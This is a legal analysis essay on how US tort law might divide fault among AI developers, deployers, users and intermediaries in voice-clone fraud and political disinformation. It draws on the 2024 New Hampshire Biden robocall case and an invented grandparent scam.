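# Allocating fault among developers, deployers and users for AI-enabled influence operations

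## The parties, the harms and the order of the questions

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to deceive people into believing or doing something. People usually call operations with political aims disinformation and those that seek money fraud. Both are much older than AI, but AI models make the material cheaper to produce. One person can now direct a model to write the scripts, clone a voice from a short recording, draw the faces of invented people and answer replies in several languages. When such an operation does harm, several companies have usually played a part besides the person who planned it, and a court may have to decide who pays and how much. In the United States that decision falls mostly under tort law, the largely judge-made law through which an injured person sues for compensation. Each state has its own version.

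Fraud and political disinformation belong in one discussion because they use the same tools and services. In January 2024, phone calls using a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters to skip a primary. A cloned voice asking a grandmother for bail money could come from the same sort of website and over the same phone lines. The companies that provide these services do the same things in both cases and could take the same precautions.

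Courts treat fraud and voter deception differently because the harms differ. A defrauded person has lost a sum of money that a judge can order someone to pay back. A voter who was deceived into staying home has lost something real, but nobody can put a price on it, and it isn't obvious whether the voter, the candidate or the person whose voice the operator copied should sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists election interference and damage to the information environment among the harms that tort law handles badly, because they do not translate easily into physical injury or property damage. The First Amendment also protects a good deal of false political speech, but not fraud. So a company could treat two customers identically and face a plausible suit over only one of them.

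### Who is in the chain

A fraudulent phone call that uses a cloned voice can involve five kinds of party. The developer is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. In this example, the model turns text into speech in any voice. The deployer builds that model into a product or service for others, such as a website where a customer uploads half a minute of audio, types a script and downloads the result. The user is the person or group that directs the model to make the deceptive content. Here, the user uploads the voice of the victim's grandson, taken from an online video, and types a plea for bail. Intermediaries pass on the message or the money. A phone carrier connects the call and a bank sends the transfer, whereas in a political campaign the intermediaries are more often a social platform and its advertising system. The victim answers the phone, believes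 what she hears, and pays.

Real chains can be longer. Van der Merwe and colleagues also list cloud providers, chip manufacturers, firms that supply tools for AI agents, and fine-tuners, who train an existing model further on new data. Most of these are so far removed from the lie that a suit against them looks unlikely. Fine-tuners are the exception, because further training can remove the developer's safeguards.

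One company can hold more than one role. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also offers ChatGPT to the public, so it is both developer and deployer. Meta trains models, offers an assistant that runs on them, and owns Facebook and Instagram, where the output may be posted. The role matters because a company can have a defence in one role that it lacks in another. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. That helps a platform carrying a user's post. The law professor Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that this defence is much more doubtful for a company whose own model produced the words.

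Open-weight models leave fewer people able to stop misuse. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep logs, and close the account of someone running a scam. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then download them, run the model on a private machine and remove the filters. Any argument that the developer was careless therefore has to be about what it tested and built in before release, and whether it should have published the weights at all.

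### What a victim has to prove

The user who commits fraud is easy to hold liable under existing law. Fraud is an intentional wrong in which a person knowingly tells a lie, means the victim to rely on it, and the victim does so and suffers a loss. In practice, scammers are often anonymous, abroad or out of money, so victims turn to the developers and deployers, which did not intend the fraud. The usual claim against those companies is negligence, which concerns carelessness and does not require bad intent.

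Choi describes negligence as having four or five elements, depending on how one counts, and the plaintiff must show that each is more likely true than not.

The first question is whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Modern courts read this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for other people, and in most negligence cases nobody disputes it. But influence operations fall close to an exception, because courts often hold that nobody has a duty to stop a third party from doing harm except in special circumstances, such as having custody over that person or having made the danger worse. A developer will argue that the scammer is such a third party, and the victim will answer that the developer made the danger worse.

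Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonably prudent person in its position would have. The standard is objective, so ignorance of a common precaution is no excuse. Following industry custom is not always enough, because the whole industry may be taking too little care. A jury ordinarily decides whether there was a breach.

Causation has two parts. Factual cause is an act without which the harm would not have happened. Proximate cause limits how far legal responsibility extends along a chain of such acts, and a plaintiff can lose on it when the link is too remote or the harm was unforeseeable. A later crime by somebody else can also break the chain, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. An influence operation always involves a later act by somebody else, usually a crime.

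The last element is damage. Carelessness alone does not give anyone a claim. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but is not negligent. The injury is typically to a person's body or property. When a plaintiff has lost only money (pure economic loss), courts often dismiss the case, though a minority allow recovery if they can limit it to an identifiable group of people.

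Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example that covers all of these elements. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage, which that person could not have done without the model, or with proper safeguards in place. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the developer is plausibly liable under existing law. If the person had instead used the model for a cloned-voice fraud, the victim's case would be a good deal weaker, even though the company's conduct was the same. The loss would be purely financial, so the parties would dispute the damage element. Factual cause would also be harder to prove, because con artists impersonated relatives on the phone before voice cloning existed, and the developer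 would argue that this one would have succeeded without it.

A plaintiff can sometimes rely on strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it took all due care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but add that courts rarely extend the category and usually decline to apply it to an object that has already left the maker's control.

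Product liability is the more realistic route. It makes a manufacturer answer for a defective product, and lawyers often describe it as strict. Choi considers that description mostly out of date, since notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability in American courts. It still differs in that the plaintiff attacks the product instead of its makers' behaviour, which only works if an AI model counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer for software was no, except where the software was part of a physical object. But by October 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), courts were treating chatbots as products rather than speech. This change helps fraud victims less than it might seem to, because a chatbot that harms its own user differs from a voice tool that a criminal uses against a stranger.

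### The order in which the questions come

Choi's list starts with duty and ends with injury. A lawyer deciding whether to take a case would do better with a different order, because some questions are cheap to answer and fatal if the answer is wrong. A judge can often dismiss a claim for lack of a recognised injury, or because of Section 230, on the written complaint alone, before either side has seen the other's documents. Questions about care and foreseeability tend to need evidence and often a jury. Phrased so that a "yes" keeps the claim alive, the questions run like this:

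1. Can the plaintiff show what happened, and which model, service and carriers had a part in it?
2. Did she suffer an injury that courts compensate, and would she have escaped it if the model had not been available or had been safer?
3. Does the claim survive Section 230 and the First Amendment?
4. Did the defendant owe her care, and take less than it owed?
5. Does responsibility reach the defendant in spite of the user's crime?
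6. If carelessness is not enough, did the defendant knowingly help the deception?
7. What percentage of the fault belongs to each party, and who actually pays?

The first question is harder than it looks. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

The sixth question concerns a route to liability separate from negligence. A company that knowingly assists a fraud can be liable for the assistance even if the answer to the fourth or fifth question is no. The victim still has to prove the fraud and her loss.

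A jury reaches the seventh question, what percentage of the blame each party deserves, only if the claim against at least one defendant has survived the first six. A developer that wins on Section 230, or because the only loss was economic, pays nothing, even if it was careless and deserves a large share of the blame. If the jury does reach the seventh question, two rules govern the answer in many states. Under comparative fault, each party, including the victim, receives a percentage of the blame. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one liable party, which must then seek the others' shares itself. The second rule can matter more than the percentages when the scammer has vanished.

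### Where American policy stood in late 2026

This sequence became more important in the autumn of 2026, when US officials began to present lawsuits as the main tool for AI safety. No single federal law was aimed at companies that develop highly capable AI (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), and the administration did not want to write one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", and he urged Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Two weeks later the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry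 accord*).

Bessent also told the committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption. This confuses liability with antitrust. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked towards voluntary standards, and Senator Josh Hawley took this to be a request for an antitrust exemption. Such a waiver would let competitors talk to each other but would not affect a fraud victim's lawsuit. However, Bracken notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, which is much closer to what Bessent described.

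The administration's position also has a smaller exception. In November the White House's AI task force asked federal agencies to give companies that report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith at least twelve months of regulatory flexibility, according to a policy newsletter summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The request concerns penalties from regulators and does not address suits by victims against AI developers.

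The obvious objection is that favouring liability is no reason to oppose rules. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause but thinks liability is pointless without suitable regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues took a milder position in 2024, arguing that tort law can fill a gap and usefully supplement regulation, but that if forced to choose one they would probably choose regulation. The objection is strongest for the political harms of influence operations, because a policy that relies on injured people to sue does little about a deception that injures nobody in a way a court can measure.

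Even for fraud, the policy relies on law that courts have barely begun to develop. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when AI agents cause damage or on how careful their makers have to be, and noted that liability is further complicated because the developer and the end user both shape what a model does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave no one liable. Weil is worried about agents acting on their own. An influence operation normally has a person behind it who meant to deceive, so somebody is liable in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone else in the chain is.

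Precedents will probably come slowly, because tort suits can take years to reach judgment and, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the great majority of viable claims settle first. A settlement may compensate the victim, but it gives later courts no ruling to follow.

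## Who did what: a real robocall and an invented phone fraud

To argue about blame, a lawyer needs a record of what each party did, what it knew at the time and what it could have done to prevent the harm. The first helps determine whether the party caused the harm, the second whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the party knowingly helped, and the third whether it took enough care. The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 is unusually easy to reconstruct because investigators subpoenaed the companies involved and two of the main participants talked to reporters.

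### How Kramer made the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, planned the operation. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, fined Kramer, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of what he did.

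On the morning of Saturday, January 20, three days before the primary, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who knew AI tools. Carpenter was a travelling magician who also did freelance web design, according to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024). He typed the script into software on the website of ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice-cloning tools, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. In the recording, a voice like Biden's told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

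Kramer had already asked Voice Broadcasting, a Texas firm that places automated calls, to send out the calls on Sunday night. He gave it a list of likely Democratic voters, the audio, and the phone number he wanted recipients to see. The number belonged to the family of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the calls. She was leading a write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed some of them to Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put them on the public phone network. Strangers began calling Sullivan that evening, and one asked to be taken off the list.

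Kramer later testified that he had meant to warn the country about AI, but his behaviour that week doesn't fit this very well. On Monday he texted Carpenter a link to a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer took public responsibility only in late February, after Carpenter had told NBC News that Kramer hired him.

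### What the others knew and could have done

Kramer has said that neither Carpenter nor the calling company knew what he was planning, which is hard to accept in full for either of them. Carpenter had the script, so he knew that a fake president would tell people not to vote, even if he did not know who would hear it. He could have stopped this version of the plan by turning down the job, though Kramer might have found somebody else.

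Voice Broadcasting had the recording for about a day before the calls went out. It also asked Kramer to let it add a sentence at the end, telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Judge Steven McAuliffe wrote in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) that this strongly implied the firm knew what was in the message. It is less clear whether anyone at the firm knew that the voice was fake or that the number belonged to a stranger.

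It is easier to establish what Voice Broadcasting and Life could have done, because they later promised to do it. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), a settlement that a judge can enforce, they agreed to require a signed statement for every caller number and to have an employee listen to each recording before a campaign starts. Kramer could have lied in a signed statement, but an employee who listened to this recording would have heard what sounded like the president asking Democrats to stay home.

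Lingo's part is the best documented, since it admitted the facts when it settled with the FCC. American carriers have to attach a grade to the internet-based calls they originate, so that other carriers know how far to trust the displayed number. The top grade means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to that number. Lingo gave the top grade to 3,978 of the Biden calls, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024) on the settlement. It had a certificate in which Life promised that it had verified its customers' numbers, past background checks on Life, and 16 years of Life's traffic. It took no further steps to find out whether Life's customer was allowed to use Sullivan's number.

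The League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over the calls, alleged that Lingo had good reason to be more suspicious. By August 2022 the carrier had received at least 517 notices tracing illegal or suspicious calls to its network, and that month the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to stop carrying illegal robocalls. If the League is right, a customer's promise was weak evidence. But by the figures Lingo admitted, it carried only about two-fifths of the Biden calls, and a lower grade would have flagged those calls without necessarily blocking them.

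ElevenLabs had the least contact with the plan. It was both developer and deployer because it made the model and sold the service. The security firm Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' software by cutting the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces and comparing them with samples from more than 100 speech systems, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg. When Bloomberg News ran the phone recording through ElevenLabs' own detector, the detector put the chance of a match at only 2%. It gave 84% for a copy that Pindrop had cleaned up.

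The company seems to have learned of the recording after the calls went out, and it then suspended the user's account. It knew that people might clone politicians' voices, because its rules allowed this only where listeners could tell it was a parody. The only hurdle Murphy and colleagues describe for a customer who wanted to clone a voice was paying by credit card. Five of the company's 40 staff handled moderation. The company could presumably have blocked clones of a sitting president's voice, but blocking famous voices would not protect a private person from a caller imitating their grandchild.

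### What happened to each party

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. He broke the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending a false caller number with intent to defraud or cause harm. His offence was therefore using Sullivan's number, and the FCC could still have fined him if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC also did not have to show that anyone believed the message, which a victim suing for fraud must show.

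Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million and promised to check callers' numbers more strictly.

In the criminal case, by contrast, a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. The state had charged him in May 2024 with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024), and 11 of each remained by the trial in June 2025. Kramer admitted organising the calls, so the dispute was over whether the statutes covered them. His lawyers said that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he had impersonated no candidate because the message never named Biden, who had not declared himself a candidate there. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that the jurors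 apparently agreed with the defence, which is a reasonable guess, though a jury doesn't give reasons.

The civil suit, *League of Women Voters v. Kramer*, comes closest to a court ruling on how to divide responsibility among those involved. The national League, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating voters, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls with artificial or recorded voices, and two New Hampshire statutes about political calls. Lingo told the court that it was a victim of the scheme, not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer* (2024). Free Speech For People (2025), a legal group that represented the plaintiffs, announced that Lingo settled in March 2025. The terms are confidential, so the public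 doesn't know whether Lingo paid the voters anything.

Life and Voice Broadcasting asked McAuliffe to dismiss the case. They argued that nobody was hurt, because all three voters had seen through the call and voted anyway, and that the call was at most misinformation. McAuliffe refused on March 26, 2025. He wrote that the Voting Rights Act covers attempts, and that the message carried a threat because it suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose or weaken their vote in November. Under that reasoning, the statute would be harder to apply to a cloned voice that gave voters the wrong polling date without a threat.

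The companies also said that Kramer alone was responsible for the content and that they had not "initiated" the calls, as the telephone statute requires. McAuliffe assumed for the sake of argument that they had not, but noted that the FCC also holds liable anyone deeply involved in placing a call. One relevant factor is whether a calling platform knowingly let clients use it for unlawful purposes. He quoted an earlier ruling that a provider of automated dialling "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he decided only that the claims were good enough to proceed. They never reached trial. In the consent judgment of May 23, 2025, which awarded no damages, the two companies acknowledged that the call could have intimidated voters.

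Kramer never answered the suit, and by defaulting he conceded the facts in the complaint. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), by Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, recommended awarding each voter $500 under the telephone statute and $1,000 under each of the two state statutes, then tripling the total to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. It also recommended barring him nationwide from making such calls again. His acquittal did not help him, since the civil claims rested on different statutes and required less proof. He filed no objection, and McAuliffe approved the report in his *Order* (2025) of November 20.

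Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The League called the judgment a critical precedent, which seems too strong because nobody argued Kramer's side and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. Courts disagree on whether they can. McAuliffe's March ruling is the better guide because lawyers argued both sides.

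No one assigned percentages of fault. The statutes prohibited a specific act and set minimum damages for it, so the court did not have to compare Kramer's blame with Lingo's or decide whether the call had kept any voter at home. Saint-Marc held Kramer liable for the calls his agents placed for him.

Neither ElevenLabs nor Carpenter was a defendant, probably because the robocall statutes cover people who place calls or misstate where they come from, and the FCC reads "initiate" to exclude those who merely have some role in the chain that leads to a call. ElevenLabs sold the tool used to make the recording. The League would probably have needed a claim like negligence to hold it liable, and brought none, so the case produced no ruling on whether the maker of the voice tool owed anyone a legal duty.

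### An invented fraud

An invented phone fraud includes the parties missing from the robocall case, and its harm is a simple loss of money. A retiree answers the phone and hears her grandchild's voice begging for money. Her bank warns her that the payment may be part of a scam, but she sends $200,000 anyway. The caller is abroad, and the police never find him. He cloned the voice with an app that required no proof of the speaker's consent. The app's owner had licensed its model from a developer whose terms required the app to collect that proof, but the developer never checked whether it did.

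In the invented case, the app's records also show that the app made the voice. A real victim might struggle to establish this, because a live call may leave only the victim's memory of it. The Biden recording was left on thousands of answering machines, so Pindrop could analyse it.

The robocall statutes would do little for her. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that the telephone statute covers AI voices, and it cited the cloned voice of a family member as an example of the danger. But damages under the statute start at $500 a violation and can at most triple, and the obvious person to sue has disappeared. To recover anything close to $200,000, she has to sue the companies under general tort law, where comparative fault may reduce her award.

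The example also separates two roles that ElevenLabs combined. The app dealt with the caller directly and asked him for nothing, while the developer wrote a sensible rule and left its business customer to follow it. The developer's position is much like Lingo's, since both relied on a customer's promise to do the checking. But Lingo was subject to a specific federal rule about verifying numbers, which the FCC could enforce. The developer has broken no such rule, so the retiree would have to persuade a court that relying on the promise was careless.

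| Party | Act | Knowledge | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robocall:** Kramer (user) | Wrote the script, chose the voters and the false number | Knew everything | Complete |
| Carpenter (user, for hire) | Made the audio for $150 | Knew the script; Kramer says he did not know its use | Could have turned down the job |
| ElevenLabs (developer and deployer) | Supplied the voice tool | Knew the general risk; seems to have learned of this recording afterwards | Could have blocked clones of a president's voice or checked consent |
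| Voice Broadcasting and Life (intermediaries) | Placed 9,581 calls | Voice Broadcasting probably knew the content, since it added a line | Could have listened to the recording and checked the number |
| Lingo (intermediary) | Gave 3,978 calls the top trust grade | Had Life's certificate; had earlier warnings, the League alleged | Could have checked the number, for its share of the calls |
| **Invented fraud:** caller (user) | Cloned the voice and lied | Knew everything | Complete |
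| Voice app (deployer) | Cloned the voice with no proof of consent | Knew that it asked for none; did not know of this call | Could have required proof |
| Developer | Licensed the model to the app | Knew the risk well enough to write a rule; did not know that the app ignored it | Could have checked, or ended the licence |
| Bank (intermediary) | Warned the retiree, then sent the money | Suspected a scam | Could have delayed or refused the payment |
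| Retiree (victim) | Sent $200,000 | Believed the voice; had the bank's warning | Could have heeded the warning or rung her grandchild |

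## Showing an injury and that the model made a difference

The New Hampshire voters did not have to prove the dollar value of their injury, because the robocall statutes set minimum damages. Negligence law sets no such minimum. A plaintiff suing a developer or deployer for negligence has to prove that she suffered a kind of injury that courts compensate and that she would have avoided it if the company had taken reasonable care.

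### When the only loss is money

The retiree's claim against the caller for her $200,000 raises no difficulty about injury, because money is what fraud victims usually lose. Her claims against the voice app and the developer are harder, because those companies were at most careless and her loss is purely economic. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) explains when courts allow a claim for such a loss. Farnsworth was the lead drafter of the volume on economic harm in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them.

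Many state courts have announced a broad economic loss rule, under which nobody can recover in tort for a purely financial loss caused by someone else's negligence. Farnsworth thinks this broad rule does more harm than good. Courts have had to carve out so many exceptions that lawyers can't tell where the rule stops, and it creates a presumption against claims that judges weren't considering when they stated it. The Institute adopted a narrower rule, which stops the two parties to a contract from suing each other in tort over money lost because one of them negotiated or performed it carelessly. Where there is no contract, the plaintiff has to show a specific reason for a duty of care, and Farnsworth wants courts to approach new situations with "agnosticism". Such a claim is still harder to bring than one for a broken leg, because everyone already has a duty not to injure other people physically.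 Under the finished volume, as Thomson Reuters describes it, creating a risk of economic loss to someone still does not by itself create a duty.

Courts have two main reasons for treating financial losses differently from physical damage. Most financial losses come out of a deal, so the parties can decide in advance who bears the risk, or buy insurance. Financial losses also usually spread further. If a truck driver carelessly destroys a bridge, the damage to the bridge is limited, but every business on the far side may lose customers. Economists add that one restaurant's lost customers are another restaurant's gain, so society is hardly poorer. Farnsworth gives this argument little weight, since courts have not relied on it and it would be perverse in a fraud case, where the offsetting gain goes to the thief.

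*Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the leading case on the fear of unlimited liability, involved a fraud that careless accountants failed to catch. People inside an insolvent rubber importer had falsified its books, and the accountants certified a balance sheet that showed it to be solvent. A lender relied on the certificate, lost its money and sued the accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected the negligence claim because he feared that a single oversight could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He did let the lender try to prove fraud, on the theory that the accountants had vouched for something they had no real basis to believe.

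The retiree is in some ways worse off than that lender, who at least relied on a document the defendants had written. She has never heard of the app or its developer, which also keeps her out of the main exceptions. Clients can sue professionals such as lawyers and accountants for careless work that costs them money, but she was nobody's client. A plaintiff can also sue a defendant who invited her to rely on its words or acts, as when a firm hires an accountant to reassure particular investors. Here, only the caller invited the retiree to rely on the voice. Even if the app's owner had publicly claimed that its voices could not be misused, that would probably not help her, because this exception requires a statement to a limited audience.

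So she would have to ask a court to recognise a new duty, and the reasons behind the rule give her some good arguments. She could not have protected herself by contract against a company she didn't know existed. Her loss is an exact sum and did not result from an injury to somebody else. Farnsworth notes that courts are more comfortable rejecting claims for economic loss when a better plaintiff can sue, such as the owner of the bridge, and here there is none. The companies would answer that a voice tool with a million customers has an unknown number of victims, which is the concern Cardozo raised.

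A court that applies the broad rule would probably dismiss her case on the written complaint. She would have a better chance in a state like New Jersey, whose supreme court in 1985 let an airline sue over flights it lost when a railway's chemical leak forced it to evacuate its terminal. That court allowed recovery because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railway could have foreseen harming. It is doubtful that the possible targets of a voice tool form such a group, because they include anyone with a telephone.

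The narrow rule affects her claim against a different defendant, her bank. Because she has a contract with the bank, a court would tend to limit her to claims under the account agreement and the banking statutes instead of letting her sue for negligence.

The economic loss rule doesn't apply to a defendant that itself committed fraud. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* puts fraud in a separate chapter, and Farnsworth explains that people don't normally bargain over the chance that the other side is lying. In 2022 a California appeals court held that the rule did not block claims that Nissan had fraudulently induced a purchase, according to The ALI Adviser. A victim's lawyer therefore has a strong reason to look for evidence that the app's operator knew what its customer was doing, because the rule may not block a claim that the operator knowingly helped.

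### Who can sue over a political deception

The Voting Rights Act let the New Hampshire voters sue even though the call had not fooled them. Ordinary tort law has no equivalent, and the people who can sue over disinformation are mostly those whom the operator lied about or impersonated.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that the defendant made to somebody else, with some degree of fault, and that damages the person's reputation. The Constitution also requires a public official or public figure to prove, by clear evidence, that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A candidate shown taking a bribe in a fake video has a good claim against whoever made it. The claim against the developer is much weaker, because the company usually learns of the video after everybody else. Many political lies, such as a message giving the wrong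 polling date, defame nobody because they aren't about a particular person.

Voice cloning more closely resembles misuse of a person's likeness. Most states let people sue when someone exploits their name, face or, in many states, voice without consent, though often only if the purpose was commercial. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the singer Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement in which a former backing singer imitated her. The imitator was human, so a plaintiff does not need to show that AI made any difference. But Kramer wasn't selling anything, so a court might treat a fake political message as outside the rule. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. The owner of a general voice app would argue that its tool has a different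 primary purpose, because most of its customers make audiobooks and advertisements.

State consumer-protection laws avoid much of this problem. An attorney general can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, often without proving that any particular person believed the lie or lost money, and can ask for penalties and a court order to stop the practice. This approach would work well against the voice app if it advertised safeguards it didn't have, but it is a poor fit for a political operation because these laws generally cover trade or commerce, which doesn't usually include lying about an election.

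Public nuisance is a claim for interfering with a right that the whole public shares, and it allows recovery for purely economic injury. Farnsworth explains, however, that a private plaintiff needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and the damage from a corrupted election falls on all voters alike. A state could bring the claim without that difficulty, but applying nuisance to elections would extend it well beyond its usual subjects, such as oil spills and blocked roads.

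### What would have happened without the carelessness

A plaintiff with a recognised injury still has to prove factual cause, usually under the but-for test, which requires her to show that she would more likely than not have escaped the harm without the defendant's conduct.

Courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, which is often closer to the real events than a world without the defendant. The retiree therefore can't base her comparison on a world without voice cloning. Against the app, she has to show what would have happened if it had demanded proof of the speaker's consent. The caller might have given up, forged the proof, used another app or telephoned in his own voice and blamed a bad line. Against the developer, she must also show that if it had checked the app, the app would have demanded that proof before the call.

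Suppose a jury thinks there is a 75% chance that requiring consent would have stopped the caller from cloning the voice, and a 75% chance that the retiree would not have paid an ordinary impostor. If the two are independent, the probability that the app's carelessness made the difference is about 56%, above the 50% she needs. If the jury also thinks there is an 80% chance that a check by the developer would have forced the app to comply, the figure for the developer falls to 45%, and her claim against the developer fails. These numbers are invented, and jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but each extra party between a careless company and the victim adds another uncertain step to the proof that the carelessness made a difference.

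She can testify about what convinced her, which is good evidence of whether an ordinary impostor would have fooled her. If she asked the caller something only her grandchild would know, and accepted a vague answer because the voice was right, a jury may well believe that the voice mattered. Records could also help, for example by showing that the caller tried the same script without cloning and failed.

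The companies would point out how much fraud succeeds without AI. In 2025, the first year in which the FBI counted AI separately in its annual internet-crime report, it received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion, so AI appeared in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. This doesn't show that AI made the scams more lucrative, because investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, made up about 70% of AI-related losses.

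The FBI's figures don't show what caused any of the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau counted complaints that referenced AI and thinks the true number could be higher. A victim who never suspected a cloned voice would not have mentioned one, while another may have mentioned a fake profile picture that had little to do with why they paid. Investment scams with no confirmed use of AI still took almost $8 billion, so a defendant can fairly argue that con artists succeed without it, though that argument is weaker against a victim who paid because she recognised a voice.

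### Substitutes for the but-for test

Courts relax the but-for test in some cases where it gives an absurd result. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Neither fire passes the test, since the other would have done the same damage, but courts treat both as causes. The retiree might benefit from this rule if two scammers had targeted her at once, each with a convincing fake. The rule doesn't answer the argument that the caller could have used another app, because that app played no part in the scam.

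Some states ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In practice the difference is often small, though a plaintiff's lawyer would prefer to argue that a cloned voice was a substantial factor in a successful lie. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as more than a remote or trivial one, but it also lets the judge tell jurors that conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. The Restatement (Third) dropped the term "substantial factor" because it had caused confusion. The test helps plaintiffs most where many small contributions add up, as in asbestos cases, and a victim of several AI-assisted lies over several months might have a comparable argument.

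A different rule helps when a victim can't tell which tool made the voice, a problem that the invented case leaves out. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. A fraud victim who had narrowed the source to two voice apps with careless makers could ask for the same treatment, but she would have to sue both makers, and there are now far more than two such tools.

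### What is known about AI and political opinion

For disinformation, the first question is whether the message changed anything, and the next is whether a human could have written it. OpenAI published a recent account of real campaigns, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on October 8, 2026, after banning accounts from Russia and Iran.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), they used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But much of the centre's published material was apparently the honest work of local employees who did not know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI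 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

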